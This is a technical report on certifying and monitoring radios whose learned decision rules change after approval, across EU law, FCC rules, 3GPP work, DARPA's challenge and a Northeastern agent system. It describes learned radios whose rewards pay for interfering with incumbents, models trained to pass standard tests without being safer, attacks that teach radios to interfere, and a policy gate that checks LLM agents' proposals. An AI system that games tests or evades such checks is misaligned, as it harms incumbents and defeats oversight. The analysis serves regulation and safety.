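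- The German electrical-industry association ZVEI said that the firmware of the radio itself never changes in most products, and that hardware limits what an update can do to power or safety. It preferred guidance.
- The radio amateurs' association, in IARU Region 1's *EC Call for Evidence* (2026), feared that the rules would catch amateur equipment, whose operators already need a licence.

Bitkom's request for numbers is fair, but a low count of known cases is weak evidence that few exist. The Commission's 2024 report observed that the sources of interference to weather radars are hard to trace because they are short-lived. ZVEI's point about hardware holds for fixed limits such as maximum power, but it doesn't cover changes to when a radio transmits or which permitted channel it chooses, because those changes need no new circuits.

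By November 2025 the Commission had concluded that the risks did not justify legislation for the time being, according to *Key Insights for Radio Equipment from the REDCA November Meeting 2025* (Green, 2025). This source is a consultant's account of a meeting of notified bodies, not an official decision. In January 2026 the Norwegian legislation tracker Europalov still listed the act as in preparation.

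### When a change requires fresh approval

Under American law, whether a software change requires a filing depends on how it affects the radio. Radios certified as software-defined need a Class III filing if an update takes them outside their approved limits or alters when they transmit. Other radios may need a filing if a change makes them perform worse than the maker reported at certification. In the 2014 proceeding, the equipment maker Ruckus Wireless suggested relaxing some restrictions on software-defined radios to encourage more makers to certify their products that way. The FCC declined to consider the suggestion because it had not proposed changes to those rules.

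In its consultation note, the European Commission explained that the Directive applies again after a software upload only if the equipment has changed significantly and someone then makes it available in the EU. An owner who modifies a router for personal use does not trigger a new assessment. A company that substantially alters equipment and resells it takes on a manufacturer's legal duties if the alteration might affect compliance.

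The Commission's explanation is not legally binding, and it leaves a gap for updates that a maker sends to products already in people's homes, because they change the product without a new sale. Bitkom's view that Article 3(2) still obliges the maker to keep such updates compliant would narrow the gap. However, the article only requires makers to construct equipment in a certain way, and EU legislators evidently thought that further provisions on software might be necessary.

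### An access point retrained every month

Suppose a maker sells an access point with a learned model that predicts which channel will give the fastest connection. Each month the maker retrains the model on data from customers and sends the new version to every unit. The maximum power, frequency range and modulation never change.

The answer depends on what the model controls. It may only rank the channels that a fixed radar detector permits, or it may also determine which pulses count as radar.

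| Situation | Model only ranks permitted channels | Model also detects radars |
|---|---|---|
| US, certified as software-defined | Probably no filing | Class III filing with new tests |
| US, other certification | Probably no filing | Filing if detection is worse than reported |
| EU, units already sold | No new assessment | No new assessment on the Commission's explanation |
| EU, units sold with the new model | Existing assessment probably still holds | Maker must assess the new version |

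The American procedure would be slow under the second design. The FCC's radar test includes at least 180 trials, so twelve versions a year would need at least 2,160. Each version of a software-defined radio would also need an official acknowledgement. A maker could do this by automating the test, but not if each access point trained its own model at home, because a thousand units would then produce a thousand new models every month.

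The first design largely protects radars, because the fixed detector can overrule the model, but the model can still change how much interference other incumbents receive. In the United States, satellites receive signals from the ground between 5150 and 5250 MHz, where Wi-Fi does not have to detect radars. Suppose a million access points within a satellite's view are spread evenly over 20 channels, four of them in that band. The satellite then receives interference from 200,000 access points. A retrained model might learn to use those four channels more often because radar detection never interrupts traffic there. If it moves another 600,000 access points into the band, the total rises to 800,000 and the combined power reaching the satellite rises by a factor of four, or 6 dB. Every unit would still pass its certification test, and the maker would probably have nothing to file in the United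 States or Europe.

If the Commission applied Article 3(3)(i) to this equipment, the maker would have to demonstrate that each monthly version complied before the access point could load it. Article 4 would also require an updated statement for each version. The maker of the first design could reasonably argue that one demonstration covers every possible ranking, because the fixed detector and power limits apply to all of them. That argument fails for a design in which the model detects radars.

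Access points that train themselves raise a different problem, because nobody loads the learned parameters into them. Bitkom complained that the Commission had not defined "software" for this purpose. If the term does not include parameters that a radio learns by itself, the article would regulate the maker's updates but not the radio's continued learning.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 addresses systems that keep learning, but only some radios are likely to fall under its stricter rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product and if one of the listed EU laws, which include the Radio Equipment Directive, requires a third party to assess the product. A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people's health and safety or property if it failed.

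The model that only ranks channels would not normally qualify, because a bad ranking mainly slows the connection. A model that detects radars is more likely to qualify, because its failure could keep an airport from detecting dangerous wind. To be high-risk, the product must also require third-party assessment, and a maker that follows EN 301 893 in full can assess its own equipment. But Article 43(3) sets conditions for makers of high-risk AI that want to use such an exemption, which implies that the exemption alone does not take a product out of the high-risk category.

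For high-risk systems, Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The maker of an access point might specify that each new version must detect every radar type at a stated rate in a fixed set of tests, and that retraining can never alter the power limits. Versions within those bounds would need no new assessment.

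This is closer to what a learning radio needs than the American classes of change or the European rules on resale, because an assessor can approve a range of future behaviour. Its value depends on whether the maker can show that training will stay within that range. Article 15 also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs bias the data it later learns from. An access point has this problem if it collects data mainly on the channels it already selects most often.

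Under the 2024 text, Article 6(1) applies from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for AI in products to as late as August 2, 2028.

### Regulators' positions on learning transmitters

In 2009 the ITU defined a cognitive radio system as one that adjusts its own operation and learns from the results, but the definition does not specify anything a laboratory could measure. At the ITU's 2012 treaty conference, governments left the international radio rules unchanged and recommended that these systems obey the same rules as any other radio. Each country is therefore responsible for the interference its learning radios cause abroad, but must work out for itself how to test them.

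In reports to the Commission in 2021 and 2023, European governments listed artificial intelligence and reconfigurable radio systems among the emerging risks for radio equipment. The Commission repeated the list in its 2024 report but did not propose a test for a transmitter that keeps learning when to transmit. It concluded that the Directive could adapt to new technology through updated standards and delegated acts.

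In the United States, a maker could bring such a radio to the FCC through its guidance procedure for new technologies. This may work for approving the first version together with a fixed limit on what later training can change. But it would be too slow if every retrained version needed new guidance, because answers take months and the maker in the example would have released several more models by then.

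## Radios that learn when to transmit, 2016–2026

While regulators debated how to approve software updates, researchers were training radios to choose channels and transmission times by trial and error. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more. The designer chooses what the radio observes, what it can do and what earns a reward, but doesn't write the decision rule, which develops from those choices and the training conditions.

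### Twenty channels and a reward

Acharya, Padhya and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Token Attention for Reliable Dynamic Spectrum Access under Bursty Primary-User Traffic*, simulated 60 incumbent devices and four secondary users on 20 channels. A central controller chooses a channel for each secondary user in each short time slot. Its task has three parts:

- **Observation.** The controller receives a record of which channels were busy in the last eight slots, a measure of how uncertain a classifier is about the type of signal on each, and the type and age of the packet waiting to be sent.
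- **Action.** It picks one of the 20 channels.
- **Reward.** For an urgent packet, a success earns 3 points and a collision with an incumbent costs 1.5. Delay costs up to 2 points a slot, plus another 5 in every slot once the packet has waited more than ten.

The controller is a neural network. It first spent 20,000 training steps imitating a simple rule of picking the channel that had recently been emptiest. The training program then ran the network for another 500,000 steps, adjusting it after each batch to make better-than-expected actions more likely. For example, if channels that have just gone quiet after a long burst tend to stay quiet, transmissions there keep earning 3 points and the network chooses such channels more often.

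### When interference pays

Suppose a radio with these rewards could also stay silent and earn nothing. If a channel is free with probability q, transmitting earns on average 3q − 1.5(1 − q), which is positive when q exceeds one third. The radio can therefore gain on average by transmitting even when an incumbent is probably using the channel. Once an urgent packet is more than ten slots old, sending it also avoids the next slot's 5-point penalty, so a 16 percent chance that the channel is free is enough for transmitting to beat silence.

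If a success earns r points and a collision loses c, transmitting raises the radio's expected reward when the probability of success, q, is greater than c/(r + c). To make the radio wait until it is 99 percent sure, the penalty has to be 99 times the reward, or 297 points for a reward of 3. Published rewards are often far from this ratio. In *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Botelho and colleagues (2025) tested a typical scheme that gives 3 points for a success, −1 for a collision and 0 for silence, which favors transmitting whenever q is above 25 percent. That is tolerable among equal radios, which all lose a packet when they collide, but it would protect a radar poorly.

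Zhang and colleagues note that radios may instead learn to stay silent if penalties are very large, because most transmissions collide early in training.

The penalty also works only if something detects the harm. A simulator tracks every collision, but a real radio usually detects only whether its own message arrived. The radio behind the ridge in the earlier television example would receive an acknowledgement from its partner and earn 3 points while the household lost its picture. Raising the penalty would make no difference because the radio would never incur it.

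### The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

From 2016 to 2019, DARPA ran a competition that was the largest test of independently designed radio networks sharing a band. According to DARPA's *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, the competition's main goal was to give radios advanced machine-learning capabilities. Matches took place in Colosseum, a test bed with 128 software-defined radios wired to an emulator that reproduced the signal paths between them.

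Five teams competed in each match, with ten radios per team. The teams did not know one another's designs, but their networks used a separate link to share the frequencies they were using, their radios' positions and their performance.

Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of the third-placed team, Zylinium, explains the scoring. A network earned points for each stream of traffic it kept delivering fast enough and without too much delay. If any of the five networks scored below a threshold, all five received the lowest score. For example, if the threshold is 50 and the networks score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40, each receives 40. If the strongest network leaves the weakest a little more room and the weakest improves to 55, the strongest receives its own score of 90, a gain of 50 points. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA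 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), a competitor's paper, observed that no team could win simply by being greedy.

In the final round, teams instead earned points for their rank in each match, and the same five teams played every match. A network that jammed all the others could expect a draw at worst. RCR Wireless reported that each network first ran in a fixed 5 MHz of its own, then had to beat that result with no fixed assignments. GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize after narrowly escaping elimination twice. It beat second-placed MarmotE by one point, according to DARPA (2019).

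### Incumbents that reported interference

DARPA added incumbents to some matches because, as *Incumbent Radio Systems in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Spectrum Collaboration* explains, existing equipment such as weather radars will remain in use for a long time. These incumbents sent the networks data on which channels they used, how much interference they were receiving and how much they could tolerate. Few real incumbents would share this data, and television sets and warships are especially unlikely to.

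When an incumbent reported too much interference, Zylinium's master radio ordered the others to stop transmitting and limited itself to two short messages a second. This addressed the combined power of all the networks, which no single radio could have measured. When the reports stopped, the radios resumed exactly as before, so they would exceed the limit again unless something else had changed.

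Zylinium's channel selection was also less protective than a rule would have been. It gave an incumbent's reservation the same weight as requests from three rival teams. If three teams had requested each of the other channels, the network would use the incumbent's. Engineers wrote this weighting by hand, but it has the same weakness as a small interference penalty, because enough demand can outweigh the incumbent's protection.

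When an incumbent transmitted in bursts, the network looked for a repeating pattern in the interference reports and transmitted only in the gaps. In one match the pattern was six seconds long. Five copies of Zylinium's network shared a band with the hardest of these incumbents, and all five reached the threshold score. Embedded Intelligence Research called the coexistence "flawless", but it relied on two features of the test bed that might both be missing with a real radar. The emulated incumbent normally repeated its pattern exactly, though software faults occasionally broke the rhythm, and its reports read exactly −12 dB whenever it was off. The Wi-Fi device that recognised every certification pulse but none of the copied radar pulses had a similar weakness.

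### Why the winners stopped using a learned strategy

John Shea, a member of the winning team, GatorWings, described its methods in a talk, *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020). He said there is "no machine-learning black box that can solve" the problem. GatorWings divided the band into 40 channels and ten time slots, making 400 blocks to fill. Each block could carry any of a hundred streams of traffic, so there were 100⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules. The team split the task into choosing channels, deciding which traffic to accept and assigning the blocks. It used ordinary optimisation for most of this and tried machine learning for choosing channels.

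In the last few weeks of the challenge, rival teams changed their strategies quickly, and GatorWings' learned channel selector "couldn't catch up". The team replaced it with an expert system, which follows rules written by people. Shea also reported that the team had too little training data and needed a cheaper simulator. Zylinium's report has "deep learning" in its title but describes expert rules and standard optimisation. DARPA's announcement described a larger role for AI and compared some teams' radios to driverless cars. Given these two teams' accounts, the challenge is good evidence that autonomous networks can divide a band among themselves within seconds, but weak evidence that learned decision rules can do so.

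GatorWings and Zylinium also depended on an elected leader within each network. *Medium Access Control protocol for Collaborative Spectrum Learning in Wireless Networks* (2021) points out that this is fragile, because someone could jam the leader or the leader could move out of range.

### Greedy neighbours and unreliable reports

Zylinium blamed its third place mainly on realising too late how aggressively other teams would use the band. Its engineers had designed the network to use as little spectrum as possible. They then added a mode that deliberately took more than it needed to disrupt the other teams. In one practice match, the network expanded from 7 MHz to 17 of the 20 MHz available whenever the weakest team's score passed 75 percent of the threshold. If Zylinium's own score was still too low, the network raised the power of its individual radios.

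This was a sensible response to the scoring, but it also shows a problem for certification. A laboratory that had tested the earlier version alongside cooperative networks would have approved it as a network that shared spectrum well. The engineers changed it within weeks because the neighbouring networks had changed, and a learning radio might make a similar change without an engineer's involvement.

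The networks' reports to one another were not fully reliable either. One team reported positions so wrong that Zylinium's software capped all distances at 5 km. Teams above the threshold did not have to report their true scores. The organisers checked whether networks used the spectrum they had declared, but the limits were loose and allowed an error of up to 39 percent on one measure. When the weakest team in a practice match stopped reporting its score, Zylinium's network stopped counting it as part of the match and later became aggressive again. This is the same mistake as assuming that a radar is absent because nobody has reported one.

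Even a network that followed every rule could not protect an incumbent from the other four networks. In one match Shea showed, another team's interference caused protection of a vehicle-mounted radar to fail. In the same talk, Shea listed certifying devices and networks among the work still to be done.

### A limit on average interference

Constrained reinforcement learning avoids having to guess a penalty such as 297. The designer keeps interference separate from the reward, as a cost, and sets a limit on it. Training then looks for a decision rule that solves

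maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where E means the average over many runs and d is the limit. In the usual method, the program maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ is the price of a violation, and the program adjusts it after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost in that batch and η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose each collision has a cost of 1, the limit is 1 percent, λ starts at 1.5 and η is 100. If the radio collides in 5 percent of slots, λ rises by 4 to 5.5. With 3 points for a success, the radio now gains from transmitting only if the channel is at least 65 percent likely to be free, up from 33 percent. λ keeps rising until collisions fall to the limit. If they fall below it, λ drops and the radio transmits when the channel is less likely to be free, so training tends to use all the interference the limit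 allows.

The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't prevent any particular transmission from interfering. A radio could stay within a one percent daily limit by interfering for 14.4 minutes during a storm, when an airport most needs its weather radar, and not at all for the rest of the day. If the average covers a thousand radios, ten of them could interfere all the time. Designers can apply the limit to each hour instead, which allows 36 seconds, but they then need far more data to tell whether the radio meets it. The training program also measures the average under training conditions, which may not include such a storm.

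### Recent claims of hard guarantees

Some recent papers claim more than compliance on average. In *SliceFed*, Mohammadi, Natanzi and colleagues (2026) trained mobile-phone base stations to divide their spectrum between services under what they call hard limits on interference and delay. Their interference cost is the amount by which a station exceeds its budget for interfering with neighbouring cells, or zero if it stays within budget. They require the expected cost to be no more than zero. In theory this is strict, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero.

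Training cannot strictly enforce the limit. The program estimates the average from recent samples and raises the penalty after violations, which discourages further ones but does not block them. In simulation, the stations met "nearly 100%" of their one-millisecond deadlines for urgent traffic, which may be a good result for a phone network but is not a hard limit.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, claim to guarantee mathematically that hard constraints will hold during operation. Their design has a fixed lower layer, which limits transmit power and keeps drones from colliding, and a learned layer, which handles matters such as delay and reliability. The limits most like a regulator's fixed emission limits therefore do not depend on learning. For the learned layer, Peng and colleagues prove that training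 converges on a decision rule that satisfies the constraints "under mild conditions". They say the constraints hold throughout learning, but violation rates in their tests were close to zero rather than zero. They also acknowledge that earlier methods which add constraints as penalties cannot guarantee limits at every instant.

Both papers model the radio's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which fixed probabilities determine what happens next, given the current situation and the radio's action. This assumption fails when other radios are also learning, because each radio's surroundings change whenever the others update their decision rules. Yang, Gao and Zhang (2026) call this the moving target problem in *LLM-Driven Large-Scale Spectrum Access*.

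### Heavier traffic and unfamiliar inputs

Acharya and colleagues trained their controller five times from different random starting points, then stopped training and tested each version on 10,000 new steps. The table shows how often a waiting packet got through at different levels of incumbent traffic.

| Method | Normal traffic | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiest recent channel | 93.3% | 89.1% | 81.3% |
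| Learned controller | 93.9% | 92.3% | 89.0% |

Learning helped most in heavy traffic. The controller never gave two secondary users the same channel, so the failures were collisions with incumbents. At the extreme traffic level, these occurred in about one attempt in nine, far above a 1 percent limit. The controller had no option to stay silent, so the study cannot show how much interference a more cautious version would cause. The test runs were new, but all three traffic levels had appeared in training, so the test provides little evidence of how the controller would handle an unfamiliar level.

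A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing an unfamiliar situation. The controller's inputs include the classifier's uncertainty about each signal. When Acharya and colleagues removed the information from this input but kept its values within the usual range, the proportion of channel choices that avoided a collision fell by 0.35 percentage points. When they set the input to zero, a value the controller had never received, the proportion fell by 2.89 points, about eight times as much. A broken sensor that always reads zero could have a similar effect in a real radio.

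### Several learners at once

In *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026) tested radars that choose their own frequencies in a 100 MHz band. They replayed signals recorded on a university campus and compared a simple rule, which transmits in the widest gap visible at that moment, with learned rules. Of the learned rules, PPO and DQN use standard reinforcement-learning methods, and M-FOS uses the researchers' own. The table shows the average bandwidth in collision, in MHz, for one of the recorded bands.

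| Method | One radar alone | Three copies together |
|---|---|---|
| Widest visible gap | 0.2 | 40.7 |
| PPO | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| DQN | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| M-FOS | 0.4 | 2.0 |

A laboratory that tested one radar at a time would have chosen the simple rule, but it performed by far the worst when several radars using it shared the band. Each radar transmits only 5% of the time, so a radar that checks the band at a single instant usually misses the others and chooses frequencies they are about to use again. The study counts those frequencies as reserved between pulses, which makes the simple rule's failure look worse than it would if only simultaneous transmissions counted.

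The learned rules did better because they had trained alongside the other radars. A mixed group of PPO, DQN and M-FOS had fewer collisions in this band, at 1.2 MHz, than three copies of any one of them, so learners of different designs can coexist. But M-FOS collided more in this band, and less in some others, when operating alongside other radars than when alone, so it is hard to predict group behaviour from a solo test. The recorded signals also could not react to the radars, as real neighbours might.

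When Elliott and colleagues trained radars separately and then put them together, the radars adapted faster than untrained ones but still had to learn to share. Those using PPO needed about 110,000 processing intervals to settle, compared with 300,000 when they learned from scratch. In a real band, other users would experience collisions during that time.

Learning radios can also settle into an arrangement that is efficient but unfair. Zhang and colleagues put nine radios on two bands with the typical reward of 3 points for a success and −1 for a collision. Two radios held the bands permanently and seven stayed silent. This used all the capacity, so it would have earned a perfect score on a test of total traffic. A reward that discouraged long occupation raised a standard fairness score, where 1 means equal shares, from 0.22 to 0.63, and the radios still used 97 percent of the capacity.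 Zhang and colleagues tried the new reward in 54 combinations of radios and bands, but ran each only once.

They also had a jammer temporarily occupy one band. The radios adapted both when it arrived and when it left, but throughout this test they chose an action at random in at least 1 percent of slots. Without these random actions, a radio may never discover that a channel is free again. Near a radar, however, some of them would violate the rules. If a regulator allowed 1 percent interference, random actions alone could use up much of that allowance.

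### Hostile transmitters

An attacker can exploit the way a radio learns. *When Machine Learning Meets Spectrum Sharing Security* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) surveys several attacks, including imitating an incumbent's signal, sending false sensing reports and jamming. Imitation drives radios off a free channel. A learning radio may keep avoiding that channel after the attacker leaves, because it gathers no new experience there.

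Other deceptions can make a radio interfere with the incumbent. False reports can make a busy channel appear free. Jamming the free channels can teach a radio that transmitting on the incumbent's channel brings the highest reward, particularly if the interference penalty is small. The attacker then never has to transmit on the incumbent's channel, and an investigator would trace the interference to the radio that had learned to use it.

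Wang and colleagues describe a defence in which a second learned system studies how devices normally behave and flags departures. These are hard to detect when normal behaviour keeps changing, because an attacker's slow changes to a radio's behaviour may look like ordinary learning. Zhang and colleagues' radios spread their transmissions over several bands, which limits the damage from a jammer on one of them. The jammer in their study followed a timetable, though, and did not respond to what the radios did.

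Radios can check reports against independent sensors, but *IU-GUARD* (2026) describes the coastal sensors at 3.5 GHz as vulnerable to false signals, jamming and physical tampering. If incumbents report their own activity instead, attackers have no sensor to deceive, but the system stores records that could reveal military schedules to anyone who breaks in.

### The 299-trial test

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a radio leaves a radar's channel in at least 99 percent of encounters, and wants 95 percent confidence in the result. If the true rate were exactly 99 percent, the chance of passing n independent trials in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 percent at n = 299:

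0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

The radio must therefore pass 299 trials without a failure. The regulator needs 473 trials if it plans to allow one failure, and 2,995 to show 99.9 percent reliability with none. The Wi-Fi radar test is much less strict, requiring only 18 detections in 30 trials for each type of short pulse.

The calculation assumes that the trials represent the encounters the radio will have in use. Passing 299 trials with one kind of pulse provides no assurance about a radar whose pulses are spaced differently. If the regulator wants the same assurance for each of ten kinds of radar, it needs 2,990 trials.

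It also assumes that the radio uses the same decision rule in every trial. If each trial takes a minute, 299 trials take almost five hours. A radio that updates itself hourly would be using its fifth decision rule by the end, and none would have passed more than 60 trials. Sixty passes support a claim of only about 95 percent reliability, and the radio may already have replaced the rule being tested. If a thousand radios learn separately, testing one version of each takes 299,000 trials.

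As with the Wi-Fi radar test, repeated submissions give bad versions more chances to pass. If a maker submits twenty versions, each with a true reliability just under 99 percent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Regulators would have to count failed submissions too, or demand more trials from a maker that keeps resubmitting.

### Carrying evidence across updates

The maker could reuse some of the evidence by replaying a large set of recorded situations through the old and new decision rules and counting how often their choices differ. If the old rule fails in at most 1 percent of those situations and the new one differs in at most 0.5 percent, the new one fails in at most 1.5 percent. These comparisons need only computing time, so a maker can run millions of them. But after ten such updates, the bound rises to 6 percent. The new rule may also lead the radio into situations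 that the recordings do not contain, or cause neighbouring learning radios to change their behaviour.

Including recordings of past failures would make the comparison more demanding, but a maker could train a radio on them until it passed without making it any safer in other situations. The regulator would need to keep some test situations secret and vary the rest at random, as the revised radar test for Wi-Fi varies its pulses.

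Another option is to stop radios from learning individually and send them all the same frozen version, as in the earlier example of the access point retrained every month. The 299 trials would then cover the whole fleet until the next release. But the radios could no longer adapt quickly, which can matter a lot. In the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, GatorWings' learned selector fell behind within weeks when its rivals changed their strategies.

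Evidence stays valid longest for parts that training cannot alter, such as a power cap, a timer or a policy gate. A laboratory's results for them still apply however often the radio relearns which channel to use, provided that no update can change these parts and that the gate receives accurate information.

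## Monitoring learned functions and gating AI agents, 2022–2026

A laboratory test provides little evidence about a learned function once it has been retrained, so the function needs supervision in use. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network specifications, began studying learned functions for the radio link in 2022. Under its approach, the network monitors each function and switches it off if it performs badly. In 2026, researchers at Northeastern University in Boston demonstrated a different approach, in which AI agents propose changes to a transmitter and a fixed program checks each proposal before it takes effect.

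### Predicting the best beam

At high frequencies, a 5G base station concentrates its signal into narrow beams. To find the best one for a phone, it normally sends a test signal on each beam in turn for the phone to measure, which uses time and capacity. *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence for 5G* (Lin, 2023) describes an alternative in which the phone measures a few beams, called Set B, and a learned model predicts which beams in a larger group, Set A, will be strongest. The model can run in the phone or in the base station.

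Suppose Set A has 32 beams and Set B is eight of them. The base station sends eight test signals, the model selects the four most promising beams, and the base station tests those four. This takes 12 test signals instead of 32.

3GPP's lifecycle for such a model has five steps:

1. The phone identifies the function to the network. It may give the number of a particular model or only report that it supports beam prediction under certain conditions, in which case the network may not know which model is running.
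2. A laboratory tests the phone under simulated radio conditions.
3. In use, the base station sometimes sends test signals on additional beams, so that the phone can measure which were really strongest.
4. If predictions become too inaccurate, the network switches to another model or falls back to the ordinary search without AI.
5. The model's owner retrains it or replaces it.

*AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy measure for the third step as the share of the last N checks in which at least one of the M strongest beams was among the K that the model predicted. If N is 20 and the model was right 17 times, its accuracy is 85 percent, and a network that required 90 percent would fall back.

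Checking uses up some of the capacity that prediction saves. If the base station measures all 32 beams on every tenth prediction, the average rises from 12 test signals to 14. If it does so on every other prediction, the average rises to 22, and half the saving is lost. Less frequent checks also delay the fallback. At the first rate, a model that had passed all its recent checks and then failed completely could make about 30 bad predictions before three failed checks brought its score below 90 percent.

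A model can score well in surroundings it does not suit. Huang and colleagues simulated a model that compresses a phone's report on its radio channel, and moved the phone from small street-level cells to large cells with high antennas. The score could rise after the move because the new channel was simpler, even though the model was now the wrong one. Switching to the right model improved the score by about 10 percent. A monitor that detects only falling scores would have missed the change. It could also raise a false alarm, because a weak signal can lower the score of a model that still fits. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the model's inputs with its training data.

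The network may also depend on the phone for the measurements. Kontes, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position Paper* that the network cannot easily detect a malicious phone that reports false scores. If the phone sends its predictions instead, someone could use them to copy the maker's model.

### Common tests and local models

Every phone has to pass the same tests, so the tests have to be simple and apply to all makers' models. Kontes and colleagues note, however, that makers may also fine-tune models or build them for one area. A model retrained for a shopping centre may have learned how the centre's walls reflect each beam. That model could fail in a laboratory's simulated street even though it works well in the shopping centre. If the maker submits a general model instead, the laboratory approves a model that the phone will not use there.

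Makers have good reason to retrain models locally. Lin describes a model that located devices in one simulated factory but was much less accurate in a second with the same clutter settings. Fine-tuning was a plausible remedy and needed only 1,000 or 2,000 examples from the second factory, compared with 16,000 for the original training.

3GPP distinguishes four ways to test whether a model generalises, which Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, set out:

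| Case | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setting A | New examples from A |
| 2 | Setting A | Setting B |
| 3 | Setting A, then fine-tuning on B | New examples from B |
| 4 | A mixture of A and B | New examples from B |

Most studies test only the first case, so they cannot show how well a model works in a new place. Gao and colleagues tested the second with models that compress channel reports, and performance fell sharply when they moved a model from one simulator to another. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost performance. This supports retraining, but it also makes the laboratory's result for the original model poor evidence about the retrained one.

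Simulated tests also share a weakness with the radar tests for Wi-Fi. Lin warned that makers could train a model on every condition in the standard, so that it performed very well in the test but worse elsewhere. 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025) states that tests should be designed to prevent this.

The same document describes tests in which several companies trained encoders, which compress a phone's channel report, to work with a decoder that another company had trained and frozen. Although all the companies had generated their data under the same simulation assumptions, the similarity between the original and reconstructed reports varied by as much as 30 to 50 percent, depending on whose data they used. When everyone trained and tested on one mixed set from five companies, the results stayed within about 2 percent of the average. A shared data set makes the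 test repeatable, but agreement on it does not show how the encoders would perform in real use.

### What 3GPP has specified

Release 19 of 3GPP's specifications covers beam prediction, positioning and channel prediction, in which a phone forecasts how its radio channel will change. 3GPP finished the core specifications in 2025, but the tests took longer. Its *Status Report to TSG* from that September listed the performance requirements as 25 percent complete, with a target of March 2026.

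3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2026) sets out what delegates had agreed by February. The beam test would use eight measured beams and 32 predicted ones, and the laboratory would turn the phone to a new orientation between runs. Delegates had not yet agreed on the simulated channel or the pass mark for this test. Channel prediction was further along, with a pass mark of 2.2 for the ratio of the data rate when the base station follows the phone's predictions to the rate when it uses random settings. According to Huang and colleagues, work on conformance tests for phones continues through 2026.

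Release 20, which runs into 2027, adds functions split between different companies' equipment, with an encoder in the phone and a decoder in the base station. According to *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025), the specification will set requirements for the encoder and define a decoder to test it with.

Li, Sun and colleagues, most of them at the operator China Mobile, explain in *Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025) that 3GPP does not standardise a model's weights or training, just as it does not standardise makers' conventional algorithms. A maker can therefore improve its model without waiting for a standards committee, but the network has to assess the model by its results.

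Delegates have argued since at least early 2024 over what to do when a model changes after sale. One proposal then was for the maker to test each update and declare the result. Another was for the phone to run a quick check before activating it. 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* (2025), from March of that year, sets out the main objections to the two remaining options:

| Option | Unresolved objection |
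|---|---|
| Test each change before activating it | May take too much time and effort for every update |
| Monitor the function in use | May not separate the model's errors from the effects of the channel, interference or other AI models; phones may measure differently |

Delegates had not yet discussed a proposal to test only major changes. Such testing would help when a model is replaced, but not when it changes through a long series of minor adjustments.

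By August 2025, 3GPP delegates had given monitoring priority. But in October, 3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2025) recorded a decision not to limit the delay in monitoring channel prediction, and in February 2026 delegates decided that Release 19 would not include a measure of the monitoring's accuracy either. For channel prediction, the preferred safeguard against a bad update therefore depends on measurements that Release 19 does not require to be prompt or accurate. Also in February 2026, delegates returned to the question for 6G.

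### A good beam pointed at the wrong place

3GPP specification *38.300v19.3.0* states that these functions aim to improve network performance and user experience. The proposed measures fit that aim. For beam prediction, they include the accuracy of the predicted signal strength and how often the strongest beam is among those predicted. None of them measures interference at an incumbent's receiver.

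Suppose two beams serve a phone almost equally well, but the slightly stronger one also points at a satellite ground station. If that beam sends 15 dB more power towards the station than the other beam, the station receives about 32 times as much interference. A model that picks the stronger beam is still scored as correct.

These measures are reasonable for mobile networks, which mostly use spectrum licensed to the operator alone. A bad prediction slows the operator's own customers, and the network can wait for several failures before it falls back. The method is hard to apply to protecting an incumbent, because a satellite dish does not report the interference it receives, whereas a phone can measure the beam it should have used. Even with such reports, a monitor would act only after the harm had begun. A regulator that wants to prevent the harm needs a fixed limit or a check on each action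 before the radio transmits.

### Agents behind a gate

*Agentic RDZ* (Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Northeastern system that provides such a check. The team built it for a radio dynamic zone, an area where researchers may transmit outside the ordinary rules as long as the zone protects incumbents. Earlier automated zones follow programmed rules and can only shut the experiment down when a fault matches none of them. The team wanted agents based on language models to find the cause and a less drastic remedy.

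The system has three agents. The Spectrum Sentinel compares the measured signals with the experiment's declared settings and looks for the cause of any difference. The Experiment Steward starts and repairs experiments and applies approved changes. The Policy Interpreter reads requests and written policies and turns a request into a grant that specifies frequency, bandwidth and power. An ordinary program called the orchestrator then compares the proposed remedies and selects the least disruptive one that should meet the limit.

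Each change an agent proposes must pass a policy gate, a descendant of the policy reasoner in DARPA's XG radios. SRI's reasoner accepted whatever evidence the strategy software supplied, whereas this gate uses a calibrated measurement and calculates the effect of the change itself. If interference is at 6.75 times the budget and an agent proposes reducing power by 6 dB, a factor of about 4, the gate calculates that interference would still be 1.7 times the budget and rejects the change. It would allow a 9 dB reduction, which would bring interference to 0.85 of the budget.

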